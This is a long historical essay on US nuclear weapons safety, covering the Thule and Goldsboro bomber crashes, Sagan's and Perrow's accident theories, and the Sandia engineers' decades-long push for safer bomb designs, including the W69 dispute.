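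About six hours into the flight, the crew complained of the cold, and foam cushions that an officer had stowed in the cabin later caught fire. Smoke filled the cabin and the electrical power went out, so the pilot ordered everyone to bail out. Six of the seven men survived. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the accident, the plane crashed on sea ice seven and a half miles from the base. The conventional explosive in all four bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear detonation.

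How close this came to Sagan's scenario depends on how likely the bombs were to produce a nuclear explosion. All four exploded without a nuclear yield, as weapons designed to be one-point safe should. The next day the Defense Department announced that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion because the bombs were unarmed. That was too confident, because "unarmed" describes only the position of a bomb's switches, and a fire or an impact can create new paths for electricity. Even after a nuclear explosion, somebody would have had to order retaliation on the basis of a single blast in Greenland. The chance of an accidental war was therefore probably small, but the planners had not considered it.

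Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara may have accepted a reduced airborne alert without knowing about one of its main risks. According to MiGFlug's *Thule 1968*, a popular account, he wanted to end the alert in 1966, partly to save about $123 million a year, but settled for four bombers a day after military leaders objected. It also reports that SAC assigned one of the four to monitor Thule and did not tell its civilian superiors, having decided that they had no need to know. The National Security Archive also describes the monitoring mission as secret.

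### Why the organizations did not learn

Perrow's original theory was mostly about the structure of technical systems. Sagan added politics to it, and Perrow credits him with showing how group interests inside the nuclear forces had made training ineffective and learning rare.

People in a large organization rank its goals differently. Some senior officers may care most about safety, while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their careers. In the 1950s, for instance, civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation warned that SAC's overseas bases were vulnerable to surprise attack. SAC officers resisted, partly because they feared outside interference and embarrassment before Congress, and the analysts prevailed only by appealing to senior Air Force leaders above SAC. That dispute was about surviving an attack, not preventing accidents, but officers who resisted a warning about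 a threat to their own mission were unlikely to accept one about accidents more readily.

Blame also discourages learning. Finding that an operator made a mistake clears the leaders, and firing him usually costs less than changing a procedure or a machine. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report anything that caused no visible damage. Near misses are therefore the events least likely to be reported to anyone who could act on them, even though people could learn from them without suffering an accident. Perrow adds that investigators who find two unusual conditions after an accident tend to blame those conditions without checking how many other sites had both and ran without trouble.

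After an accident, an organization must also be seen to act, which Sagan thinks is one reason it adds backups, whether or not they help. Another reason is that a new backup can bring a unit more money, people and independence. SAC's wish for its own warning source at Thule fits this well.

Sagan is suspicious of strong military culture, which high reliability theorists count as an asset. A close-knit, disciplined unit may care too much about its reputation, look down on outsiders and dissenters, and eventually cover up problems. He found crashes of nuclear-armed B-52s that were missing from the official histories, and a case in which an unstable pilot had deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's bombs.

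Secrecy makes all of this worse because few people can contradict a false report. Sagan argues that in countries that build nuclear weapons covertly, restricting information to small groups prevents thorough monitoring of safety, and the lack of public debate leaves narrow military interests unchallenged. The United States debated its nuclear policy in public, but the Thule flights and the Malmstrom investigation look much like what he describes.

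Still, secrecy did not always prevent learning. Sandia, for example, searched at length for the loose nut that had moved the arming switches of four bombs in 1962. Blame may explain the difference. No one was at fault for the loose nut, but an honest report from Malmstrom could have ended several careers. If so, Sagan's theory applies best to human errors and violations, and less well to hardware faults that a laboratory could investigate without accusing anyone.

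### Schlosser's *Command and Control*

In 2013 the journalist Eric Schlosser brought the argument to a much wider public with *Command and Control*, which alternates between the 1980 explosion of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, and a history of American nuclear strategy and weapons safety. According to Borrie's summary, Schlosser argues that the lack of a nuclear detonation in any of the many accidents is no reason for confidence, and that the number of close calls should cause alarm about the system that produced them.

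Sagan reviewed Schlosser's book in "On the Brink," published in The American Scholar, and called it "strange and powerful." He recognized his own themes in it. After Damascus, for example, the Air Force blamed an airman who had died there and spared the system's designers and the senior officers in charge. Sagan also agreed with Schlosser that the end of the Cold War had not removed the danger, citing August 2007, when crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody had double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed that someone else would, which Sagan calls "the problem of redundancy problem." He thought that Schlosser had, if anything, understated the risk, because the pilots did not know what they were carrying and so would not have followed the procedures for nuclear weapons in an emergency.

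But Schlosser's history also contains a success story, which Sagan acknowledges in his review. Engineers at Sandia, among them Bob Peurifoy and Stan Spray, designed better safety devices and eventually persuaded the Pentagon to install them, often against opposition from Air Force officials who feared a loss of readiness. That opposition supports Sagan's claim that operators resist safety measures that threaten their other goals. The devices themselves fit less well with the idea that safeguards tend to defeat themselves, since Sagan clearly believes they made the weapons safer. Schlosser's book therefore supports the political half of Sagan's theory more strongly than the half inherited from Perrow.

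### The replies

The Berkeley researchers answered Sagan in a 1994 exchange in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. In his contribution, "A Strawman Speaks Up," Todd La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that good organization guarantees safety. It had described how some organizations achieve remarkable records, and he saw this as a complement to Perrow's work, not a rival theory. The group's writing partly supports him. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) begin *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* by granting that the idea of "normal" accidents seems well grounded in experience and theory.

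Perrow wrote in the same journal that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity." In his reply, Sagan called for a political theory of reliability. The Berkeley group had listed what reliable organizations do, such as putting safety first, but whether leaders do this depends on who holds power and what they must give up for it. His point is fair, because a list of good practices is of limited use without some idea of when an organization will adopt them.

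A more damaging charge is that nothing could refute normal accident theory. If the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation were 1 percent a year, an explosion would be practically certain over enough centuries, yet the chance of getting through 40 years without one would be about 67 percent. Perrow gives no yearly figure that could be tested against a clean record, so a believer can always say that the accident has not happened yet. He also admitted, in a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have partly inferred how complex and tightly coupled a system was from how often it had accidents. They point out that he puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category despite their very good safety records, while he counts oil refineries and chemical plants, which often have accidents, as manufacturing, a safer category.

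Sagan's version is easier to test than Perrow's because it includes predictions about behavior. If the archives had shown that officers promptly reported their mistakes in 1962 and commanders changed the procedures, he would have been wrong. The record is mixed. The Air Force redesigned its bomb racks after accidental drops, but it apparently learned little from the missile crisis.

Sagan's argument about backups also has limits. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan's later work on guards at nuclear sites, Bunn notes that the problems with redundancy show only that planners must think carefully before adding guards. More guards might still bring a large benefit, as Sagan acknowledges. Leveson and colleagues add that duplicating protection is among the least effective ways to make a system safer. Designers can often remove a hazard instead, which may also simplify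 the system. Grounding the armed bombers removed the hazard at Thule.

Leveson and colleagues remark that the near misses Sagan collected could show either how lucky the country was or how well its defenses worked. Tertrais takes the second view in *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), which examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, prudent, and that none of the incidents came very close to catastrophe. Pelopidas and three colleagues reviewed similar cases in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) and concluded that the world had been lucky, because disaster was often averted only by individuals who trusted their own judgment over their systems or orders.

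The two sides disagree mainly about whether a sensible officer counts as part of the safety system, and less about what happened. If the armed forces selected and trained people to stay skeptical under pressure, their good judgment was a safeguard that worked. But if these people had to break the rules to prevent a disaster, someone else on duty might have followed the rules and failed to prevent it. Sagan leans towards crediting luck, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever. Given the stakes, this is a sensible rule for making decisions under uncertainty, but we can't use it to estimate how large the risk was.

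Sagan's verdict is milder than his book's reputation suggests. In a passage that Milan (2016) reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the military commands performed "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He denies that they were incompetent and says politicians had asked them to do the impossible. Most of his evidence, though, concerns operations: flights, alerts, warnings and reports. Once the bomber hit the ice near Thule, no procedure could help, and whether there would be a nuclear explosion depended on how engineers had built the four bombs.

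## The case that safety came from civilian engineers and Congress

The engineers who had built those four bombs worked for a civilian agency, and they did not always agree with the armed forces that a weapon was safe to deploy. A third account of the record starts from these disagreements. In this account, the weapons did become safer under secrecy and military officials did often resist the changes, but the improvement came because a civilian agency inside the secret system could object and Congress could force a decision when officials ignored the objection.

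*Guarding the Guardians* (1992), political scientist Peter Feaver's study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, distinguishes two ways for civilians to control a military. Under delegative control, they set the goals and leave officers to run operations. Under assertive control, they intervene in operations and build in checks on what officers can do. Delegative control tends to favor "always" and assertive control "never." Feaver focused mainly on who holds the weapons and who can fire them, but the distinction also applies to who has the standing to call a weapon unsafe.

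Most of the evidence on that point comes from Stevens's history of safety work at Sandia. The National Security Archive (2022) published it after an eight-year freedom-of-information request, during which the Energy Department raised the history's classification. Stevens took part in many of the disputes he describes and took sides in them.

### The right to object

In May 1961 President Kennedy made the Defense Department responsible for safety problems with the weapons in its custody and directed the AEC to help solve them. Disagreements between the two would go to him. In a 1975 paper, Stevens and Marvin Gustavson of the Livermore laboratory gave a rationale for this arrangement, which they called dual judgment. The Pentagon would argue mainly for military effectiveness and the civilian agency for preventing accidental and unauthorized explosions, so neither had to work against its own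 main purpose. A single agency with both goals could settle the conflict in private, probably in favor of whichever goal its officials' careers depended on.

The civilian side made many of its objections in the groups that reviewed the safety of each weapon system. The AEC had one vote and military organizations had the rest, but an outvoted member could attach a minority opinion to the report. From 1960 to 1975 the civilian member submitted more than 90 percent of these opinions. One or more officers joined him in about 30 percent of cases.

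One such opinion concerned the Polaris A3 submarine missile. In 1970 the AEC's Richard Shay and two military colleagues warned that a knowledgeable crew member could get past the metal shields around the launch circuits and launch a missile. The Navy proposed changes, and the two military colleagues dropped their objection. Stevens had once cut tubing made of the same alloy at an oil refinery, so he put Shay in touch with Sandia's metallurgists, and a demonstration showed how easily someone could penetrate the shield. The Navy eventually had to change equipment and procedures across the fleet, which cost millions of dollars.

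The 1972 dispute over Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, began inside the Army. On the advice of a Sandia engineer, the Army's own safety committee unanimously found that the circuits connecting the warheads to their missiles might not prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. The Army's project office, worried about its schedule, appealed to Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy. Walske, who had set the one-in-a-million standard himself, was annoyed to see a looser figure on the Army's slide. Stevens told him that even the looser figure had no support, because the hardware's behavior in a fire or crash was unpredictable.

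Walske ordered a joint investigation. Jack Hickman of Sandia found that a single short circuit from a large generator could burn through an open safety switch and trigger the launch functions of the Sprint, one of the missiles. Engineers corrected that fault. For problems they could not fix in time, a new rule required each warhead to stay disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo.

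In both cases the objection reached Walske, who took it seriously. His successor, Donald Cotter, reacted differently to the next one.

### The Fowler letter

Robert Peurifoy, who had joined Sandia in the early 1950s, took charge of a weapon development directorate there in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile in light of Sandia's recent findings about how fires and crashes affect electrical parts. He concluded that weapons carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk, and proposed refitting four older bomb types with enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), Sandia's new system of strong and weak links.

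The first opposition came from Sandia itself. At a meeting of senior managers on 1 February 1974, the vice presidents Tom Cook and Al Narath won the argument against a refit. They said that it would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on advanced research. In April, Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took their case to Major General Ernest Graves, the Army officer who ran the weapons program at the civilian agency's headquarters. Graves listened but did not commit himself, so Peurifoy and Fowler decided to put their concerns on record.

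In his letter to Graves of 15 November 1974, Fowler recommended a ten-year program to retire seven types of air-delivered weapon or refit them with the new safety system, and to replace four more with weapons the government already planned to build. In the meantime, Fowler wrote, the secretary of defense should be told about the risk of keeping these weapons on aircraft ready for immediate takeoff, and the government should limit such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons." Stevens thinks only one earlier document, a 1957 review of the first sealed-pit weapons, had a comparable influence on nuclear safety.

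Some people at the Pentagon called it "the Halloween letter" because of the shock it supposedly gave Cotter. Cotter and Graves then visited Sandia, where Stan Spray, who led its work on safety design, showed them weapon parts that had been burned or crushed in tests and real accidents. This became known as the Burned Board briefing, after a charred circuit board in the display. By Stevens's account, which this report cites secondhand, the two men were so angry that their comments "defied reason." According to the National Security Archive, they saw the presentation as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. Cotter had spent much of his career at Sandia, and Stevens lists him among the ten people there who contributed most to weapon safety, security and control.

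The visit did prompt Cotter's executive secretary, Air Force Colonel Richard Brodie, to act quickly to require a less sensitive conventional explosive in the B77, the only new weapon then in development. Sandia kept giving the briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it.

### Studies, plans and a missing budget

The main official reply to the letter was a joint safety study of the whole stockpile, which the Pentagon approved in May 1975. Stevens describes the response to Fowler as "mostly delaying actions" in the form of demands for a detailed study of each weapon, but he also praises the joint study's high technical quality. Both judgments may be right, since the study could have been technically strong and still delayed a decision.

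According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's 1987 history, Sandia's experts were disturbed that officials treated the lack of any accidental detonation as a reason to go slowly. The experts identified four weapons that needed urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike Hercules antiaircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket.

By then Brodie had retired from the Air Force and joined Sandia as Peurifoy's assistant. In late 1977 he worked out a schedule of retirements, refits and replacements that the existing factories could handle. The plan reached the Pentagon in September 1978. The following March, the Pentagon endorsed the plan's goal "in principle," accepted two refit programs, asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and excluded another 17. It preferred replacing weapons to refitting them, and would consider refits only if they did not interfere with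 new production. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget did not include the money requested for the improvements. The government eventually carried out three hardware refits and met many of the plan's other aims by retiring weapons early or changing how it deployed them.

Cost was one reason the military went slowly, and some civilians shared the concern. The B77 became so expensive that the government canceled it in December 1977, and Livermore complained that Sandia's safety system was pricing new weapons "out of the market." Stevens blames the B77's cost on the many other new technologies in the bomb.

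Some people also doubted that the danger was real. After Peurifoy briefed the Air Force's inspector general, Major General Howard Leaf, in 1980, Leaf asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to check whether old weapons would behave unpredictably in accidents. Smith thought that damaged circuits would short to ground, so no power would reach the dangerous parts and the weapon would be a dud. Stevens calls this "incredibly naïve." Smith could still have been right about most accidents, since he and Sandia disagreed mainly about the rare fire in which current flows somewhere other than to ground. Leaf didn't dismiss the warning, and the Air Force improved firefighting at SAC bases and changed how alert crews started B-52 engines.

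The issue with the B61-5 bomb, which reached production in 1977 with most of the new safety features, was readiness. The older F-4 fighter could not send the bomb the electrical signals it needed in flight, so the Air Force had asked for a switch that bypassed one of its two safety components. Under the proposed rules, crews would set the switch when they loaded the bomb and leave it set for the whole alert. Sandia objected that stray voltages from the F-4 had caused several incidents in four years, including one that operated a bomb's safety component.

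The Energy Department, which had taken over the weapons program that year, was supposed to act as a civilian check on the military. Its headquarters took offense at Sandia's objection and told the laboratory to stop replying to it directly, while its Albuquerque office had already approved the interim rules. A field review in West Germany then endorsed the rules. Leon Smith of Sandia put on record his view that crews could wait until just before takeoff to set the switch, but Sandia let the matter drop, partly because the F-4 would soon lose its nuclear role.

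### The W69 warhead

By the late 1980s the dispute had narrowed to the W69, the warhead of the short-range attack missile (SRAM), which B-52s carried on alert. The government had canceled several programs to replace or upgrade the missile, so waiting for a better weapon had not worked.

On 26 February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president of Sandia, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of weapons programs at the Energy Department. He invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, a committee of senior officials that Congress had recently created, to Sandia for a safety briefing. Wade did not reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the problem with the under secretary of energy. The under secretary agreed that it was serious and that both cabinet secretaries should have heard about it, then named Wade to handle it. Stevens describes the letters that Wade exchanged that year with Robert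 Barker, who held Walske's old job at the Pentagon, as "evasive actions." Wade and Barker had worked together in Livermore's nuclear testing program.

In July 1988 a panel under Gordon Moe, a defense contractor reviewing the Energy Department's safety management, reported that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until someone resolved the open issues. Early in 1989 Welber signed one more letter, which also went unanswered. The draft was addressed to the under secretary, but he softened it and sent it to Wade instead, hoping to stay on good terms with the office he reported to.

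On 26 April 1989, Senator John Glenn of Ohio, who was in New Mexico campaigning for a colleague, spent half a day at Sandia. After hearing Peurifoy, Glenn asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the matter, and said he would raise it on a trip they were about to make together. Moe soon had a contract to brief Watkins and the new secretary of defense, Dick Cheney. Moe wanted Peurifoy there, but Peurifoy's boss refused to approve the travel, and Sandia's new president, Al Narath, who had opposed the refits in 1974, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day. Narath eventually let him make the trip.

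That fall a joint committee ordered a safety study of the missile. Barker's terms for the study required numerical probabilities, although the Energy Department had long maintained that nobody could calculate them for damaged hardware. The department's member of the safety review group had already written a minority opinion that the missile did not meet the standards. Meanwhile, officers on Barker's and Wade's staffs resisted attempts to mention the W69 warhead in the annual safety report to the president.

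In the spring of 1990, members of the congressional armed services committees asked the directors of the three weapons laboratories about the missile. All three expressed concern, Livermore's director most strongly. On 25 May the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert, and described the dispute between the two departments. In early June Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers until the study was complete. The study, finished in July, found the missiles' safety inadequate. On 9 December, 16 years after the Fowler letter, Cheney permanently banned loading them on alert bombers in peacetime.

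| Event | Date | Time until the missiles came off alert |
|---|---|---|
| Fowler letter | November 1974 | 15½ years |
| Pentagon endorses stockpile improvements in principle | March 1979 | 11 years |
| Peurifoy's letter to Wade | February 1988 | 2 years 3 months |
| Glenn's visit to Sandia | April 1989 | 13 months |
| *Washington Post* article | May 1990 | 2 weeks at most |

Congress also sought an outside opinion. In June 1990 the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists: Sidney Drell of Stanford as chairman, John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and the Nobel laureate Charles Townes. In their report, released that December, they said that safety should be the weapons program's top priority and that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended. New computer models suggested that an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely for some warheads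 than previously thought. Only about a quarter of the stockpile had the less sensitive explosive, and about a tenth had cores designed to contain plutonium in a fire. The panel was also concerned about the new W88 submarine warheads, which lacked that explosive and surrounded a rocket motor filled with energetic propellant. Stevens considers the report the first broad account of nuclear weapon safety that the public could easily get.

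### How much credit the civilians deserve

The intervals in the table suggest that publicity mattered more than the formal right to object. A civilian engineer could write a minority opinion, but the Pentagon could outvote the Energy Department six to two on the Nuclear Weapons Council's safety committee, and the Energy Department had no veto. The National Security Archive gives some credit for the decision to the laboratory directors' testimony. Stevens calls the idea that the directors triggered it "nonsensical" and reports that they were unprepared for the questions. In both accounts, decisive action came only after the dispute became public.

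The timing weakens the case for giving Congress most of the credit. The Berlin Wall had opened seven months before Cheney's first order, so taking a missile off alert was a much smaller sacrifice for the country in 1990 than it would have been in 1974. President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert in September 1991, so congressional pressure may have removed the W69 from alert only about 15 months early. Congress had also heard about the wider problem from Sparks in 1980, at a dangerous point in the Cold War, yet improvements were still slow. In 1985 a presidential commission was distressed to find that they had taken more than five years.

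The dispute was also not simply between civilians and soldiers. Cook, Narath and Wade were all civilians who slowed progress, while Brodie, a career Air Force officer, did as much as almost anyone to plan the repairs. Long careers at Sandia did help, since Peurifoy was still working on the problem 15 years after he first raised it. Stevens thinks the Energy Department's role in safety weakened in the late 1970s, though he saw no sign of a conspiracy. He thinks this happened partly because several long-serving safety advocates had left and partly because Congress had abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

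The laboratories also had interests to protect. In 1975 the government was considering moving the whole weapons program to the Defense Department, and Peurifoy and Cotter recognized that safety and control would be the central issue. Stevens and Gustavson wrote their paper on dual judgment for that review, and it supplied the argument for leaving the program where it was. Sandia's engineers therefore had a professional reason to believe that the armed forces could not judge safety alone. But self-interest does not explain the Fowler letter well, because the letter drew attention to flaws in Sandia's own designs, and Sandia's managers had tried to avoid it for that reason.

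Stevens is more reliable on letters and dates than on motives. He retired in 1985 and pieced together the W69 story from documents and colleagues while consulting for Sandia, at times directly for Peurifoy. He admits that other interpretations are possible, and the National Security Archive notes that a complete history would need more from the military commands and the Pentagon. The best support for his side is the July 1990 study, which used the numerical method Barker had insisted on and still found the missile unsafe. However, the study was not fully independent, because Sandia's risk analysts did much of the work.

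## How close the Goldsboro bombs came to exploding

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped both of its Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. Sandia could take these bombs apart to study a real accident, whereas the dispute over the W69 concerned one that had not happened. Within weeks, engineers knew, part by part, how far each bomb had gone towards a nuclear explosion. One had completed every step that falling could trigger, and a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. People who accept these facts still disagree about whether the country was well protected or lucky.

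The best evidence is in two Sandia reports from February 1961, one by J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland and the other by H. D. Bickelman, a safety specialist who flew to the site. The National Security Archive posted both in 2022. The de Montmollin and Hoagland report had far fewer deletions than in an earlier release, and Bickelman's had first become public only a year before.

### The breakup

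The bomber was on an airborne alert mission from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro. According to *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961), it was refueling over the Atlantic when the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel. Then the leak grew much worse, and the bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes.

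The base then called the aircraft in to land. At about 10,000 feet the pilot began a simulated landing, a normal check of whether a damaged bomber still handled properly, and lost control. The aircraft had apparently lost all or part of a wing. Five of the eight crew members got out alive. They said that both bombs were still aboard when the crew left and that the arming controls were on safe.

The empty bomber broke apart at about 9,000 feet. Each of its bombs had a yield of about 3.8 megatons, some 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. If either had exploded, it would have done so on hitting the ground, which produces far more fallout than an explosion high in the air. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, estimated that one such explosion could have spread fatal levels of fallout over nearly 1,000 square miles.

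### Weapon 1

Before dropping a Mark 39 in wartime, the crew had to pull a lanyard in the cockpit to remove safing pins from the bomb, and send a 28-volt signal to turn its arm/safe switch from safe to arm.

The rest was automatic once arming rods slid out of the falling bomb and set off its generator. A pressure switch sent current from the low-voltage battery to the arm/safe switch. If that switch was set to arm, the current closed another switch, which connected the firing unit to the high-voltage battery. The timer activated this battery after 42 seconds, and on impact a crush switch in the bomb's nose released the firing unit's charge into the detonators.

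The crew had done neither of their two tasks. But as the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the lanyard, and the pins came out of Weapon 1, in the rear bomb bay. Bickelman found the pin holes undamaged, so the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as they would have if someone had pulled them on purpose. From then on the bomb behaved as if a crew had dropped it. Its parachute opened, the timer ran out and both batteries fired. But the arm/safe switch was on safe, so the current stopped there and the firing unit never charged. The bomb landed upright, with its nose 18 inches deep in the soil and its parachute in the trees.

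The table combines Bickelman's findings with those of Ross Speer, the AEC's official observer.

| Step in a normal drop | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods come out | Yes | Yes |
| Generator fires the low-voltage battery and starts the timer | Yes | Yes |
| Parachute opens | Yes | No |
| Pressure switch closes | Fully | Partly |
| Timer runs for 42 seconds | Yes | No, it stopped after 12 to 15 |
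| High-voltage battery fires | Yes | No |
| Arm/safe switch passes current | No, it was on safe | No, though its indicator showed "arm" after impact |
| Second switch connects the firing unit | No | No, the impact destroyed it |
| Firing unit charges | No | No |

Two switches were therefore open in Weapon 1 when it landed, but they amounted to one barrier because the second would have closed as soon as the first let current through. The second switch was meant to keep the firing unit safe if a fire set off the high-voltage battery, so it offered no independent protection once the bomb had armed itself.

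The evidence about the switch is good but somewhat indirect. A disposal team had already disarmed and dismantled Weapon 1 by the time the investigators first saw it. Fire had badly damaged the controls in the aircraft, and Bickelman relied partly on the condition of the bombs to infer that the controls had been set to safe.

### Weapon 2

Weapon 2 fell without a working parachute, broke up and buried itself in waterlogged farmland, leaving a crater five feet deep and nine feet across. Its conventional explosive had not detonated, although people at the site first assumed it had. Diggers needed about a week to reach the first stage, which held the intact explosive, some 20 feet down. They never found the second stage, which contained enriched uranium. The government later paid the landowner $1,000 for the right to stop anyone from digging deeper than five feet there.

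The bomb's rack was found about a mile away, near the aircraft's tail. The pins in the rack's release mechanism were still in place, and a large piece of the bomber was still attached. A secure rack could keep a crew from dropping a bomb by mistake, but it was little use once the aircraft had broken up.

The discovery that has caused the most confusion came during the digging. Jack ReVelle, a disposal officer, recalled in 2013 that his sergeant reported finding the arm/safe switch. When ReVelle said that was great, the sergeant replied, "Not great. It's on arm." Speer wrote that he and his colleagues "wondered why bomb No. 2 had been a dud."

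Sandia's engineers took the switch apart and found that it had been on safe when the bomb left the aircraft. The shock of landing had turned the indicator to "arm," but it had also torn the moving parts away from the contacts, which had never reached the armed position.

The timer would have kept Weapon 2 from exploding in any case. An object dropped from rest falls ½*gt*², or about 2,300 feet in 12 seconds and 3,600 feet in 15. Bickelman used the fall time to estimate that the bomb had come free at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, though he cautioned that nobody knew how fast it was already moving. A fall from 10,000 feet takes only about 25 seconds, or slightly longer with air resistance, so with its parachute closed Weapon 2 could not have stayed in the air for 42 seconds even if it had fallen out when the breakup began.

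Weapon 2 was not close to detonating. Its high-voltage battery had not fired, so nothing could have charged the firing unit, even if the shock had not damaged the switch contacts. The headline of WTKR's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated* (2014) is therefore wrong. One source of the error was the National Security Archive's first announcement of the de Montmollin and Hoagland report, on 9 June 2014, which suggested that Weapon 2 could have detonated if the contacts had been intact. Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) repeated the claim. The National Security Archive updated its page two days later, and the page now describes Weapon 2 as "not close to detonation."

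Even Sandia's own historian, Richard Brodie, described Weapon 2 incorrectly in his 1987 safety history. In an extract that Wellerstein reproduces, Brodie wrote that the pin had come out of only one bomb and that the other bomb's explosive had detonated on impact. Both statements contradict Sandia's reports from 26 years earlier. Brodie had access to classified files and no reason to embellish, so the errors look like a lapse of institutional memory.

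Several smaller errors also circulate:

- Some accounts give the yield as 24 megatons. This figure goes back to a 1962 book by the physicist Ralph Lapp, who may have confused the Mark 39 with a larger bomb.
- An account reproduced in Hansen's *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* describes the bombs as lacking their nuclear capsules. Hansen thought they were most likely sealed-pit weapons, and the 1961 reports confirm that they were complete. Wellerstein suspects that people confuse them with a bomb lost off Georgia in 1958.
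- The National Security Archive calls the switch that stopped Weapon 1 the T-249. That was the control box in the aircraft. The switch inside the bomb was the MC-772.

Wellerstein also answers the objection that a hydrogen bomb is very hard to set off by accident because all its detonators must fire together. This is true of a bomb in a fire, but Weapon 1's own firing system was going through the steps to fire all the detonators together, as it would over a target. One-point safety, which prevented a nuclear yield at Thule, would therefore have given no protection.

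### Four descriptions of one switch

The first people to examine the bombs were fairly calm about them. Bickelman wrote that both bombs' safety features had behaved normally and that the arm/safe switch, "the primary safing device," had prevented full operation of Weapon 1. De Montmollin and Hoagland agreed about the switch but concluded that pins on a lanyard could not be relied on to keep the sequence from starting in this kind of accident. They wanted an existing modification that made the pins unnecessary to be fitted as soon as possible.

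General Power of SAC had complained about the same lanyards in 1959 and proposed getting rid of them, according to the National Security Archive. He was right that they were a poor device, but his objections were operational and apparently did not include the risk that a crash could pull them.

Robert McNamara had become secretary of defense three days before the accident. In January 1963, at a meeting with State Department officials, he argued against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, partly because an accident might start a war. He cited crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which "the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross," had averted a nuclear explosion. The meeting notes do not identify the Texas crash, but it was probably the 1958 accident near Abilene, in which a Mark 39's conventional explosive detonated without a nuclear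 yield. McNamara was arguing for a policy and was not a weapons engineer, but crossed wires could have turned the switch to arm if a live 28-volt wire had touched the wire leading to it.

In an October 1969 memo, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, corrected a popular account of the accident. He thought it had exaggerated several things, including the yield, but he agreed that the danger had been real. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought a short circuit to the arming line was credible during a midair breakup and could have caused a nuclear explosion. KVPR's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* quotes the memo, in which Jones concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert.

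When the memo became public in 2013, some readers took it as proof that luck had prevented an explosion. In Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, credited humanity's survival of the nuclear age partly to "divine intervention and plain dumb luck." The obvious reply is that the switch was there to stop an unintended explosion, and it did. In a film that Sandia made for its own staff, Stevens observed that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed, while others could say that every switch but one had operated.

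### Design or luck

People usually describe how close Weapon 1 came to exploding by counting steps. Jones counted three failures among four safety devices, and McNamara said in 1983 that the bomb had gone through six of the seven steps to detonation. Most of the steps were not independent of each other, so these counts make the accident look like a more extraordinary run of bad luck than it was. Once the pins were out and the bomb was falling, the generator, batteries, pressure switch and timer worked as they would in any drop, since their purpose was to make the bomb go off at the right time and place. Only the pins and the arm/safe switch were there to prevent a detonation if the bomb fell without an order, and the breakup removed the pins.

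The way the arm/safe switch held supports the case for design. The engineers had made it require an electrical signal that the crew controlled. Falling could not supply that signal, so a crash could not defeat the switch merely by imitating a deliberate release.

A bomber that breaks up in flight also tears through cables that may still carry current. The arm/safe switch was not designed to rule out accidental activation by this current, and it would respond to 28 volts from any source as it would to a signal from the crew. Brodie asked in 1987 how anyone could argue that, in a severe accident, 28 volts would never reach a wire that might be tens of feet long.

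Switches of this type had already operated inadvertently. An engineer in the Sandia film, quoted by Wellerstein, counted "some 30-some incidents" and considered it fortunate that the Goldsboro bombs had not had the same trouble. This could happen without a crash, as when a loose nut armed four Mark 28 bombs in 1962. According to Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, the laboratory later gave priority to aircraft-delivered weapons when it studied how the stockpile would behave in accidents, partly because such incidents were so frequent.

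Weapon 1 could have exploded in two ways, which were probably not equally likely. One is that an earlier fault might have already set the switch to arm when the aircraft broke up. If all thirty-odd incidents had occurred on SAC's first 6,000 or so airborne alert flights, a switch would have been wrongly armed on about one flight in 200. This figure is very rough, because many of the incidents must have happened on the ground or in later years, which would make the true rate lower, while unnoticed faults would make it higher. Still, it suggests that an earlier fault was unlikely to coincide with a crash.

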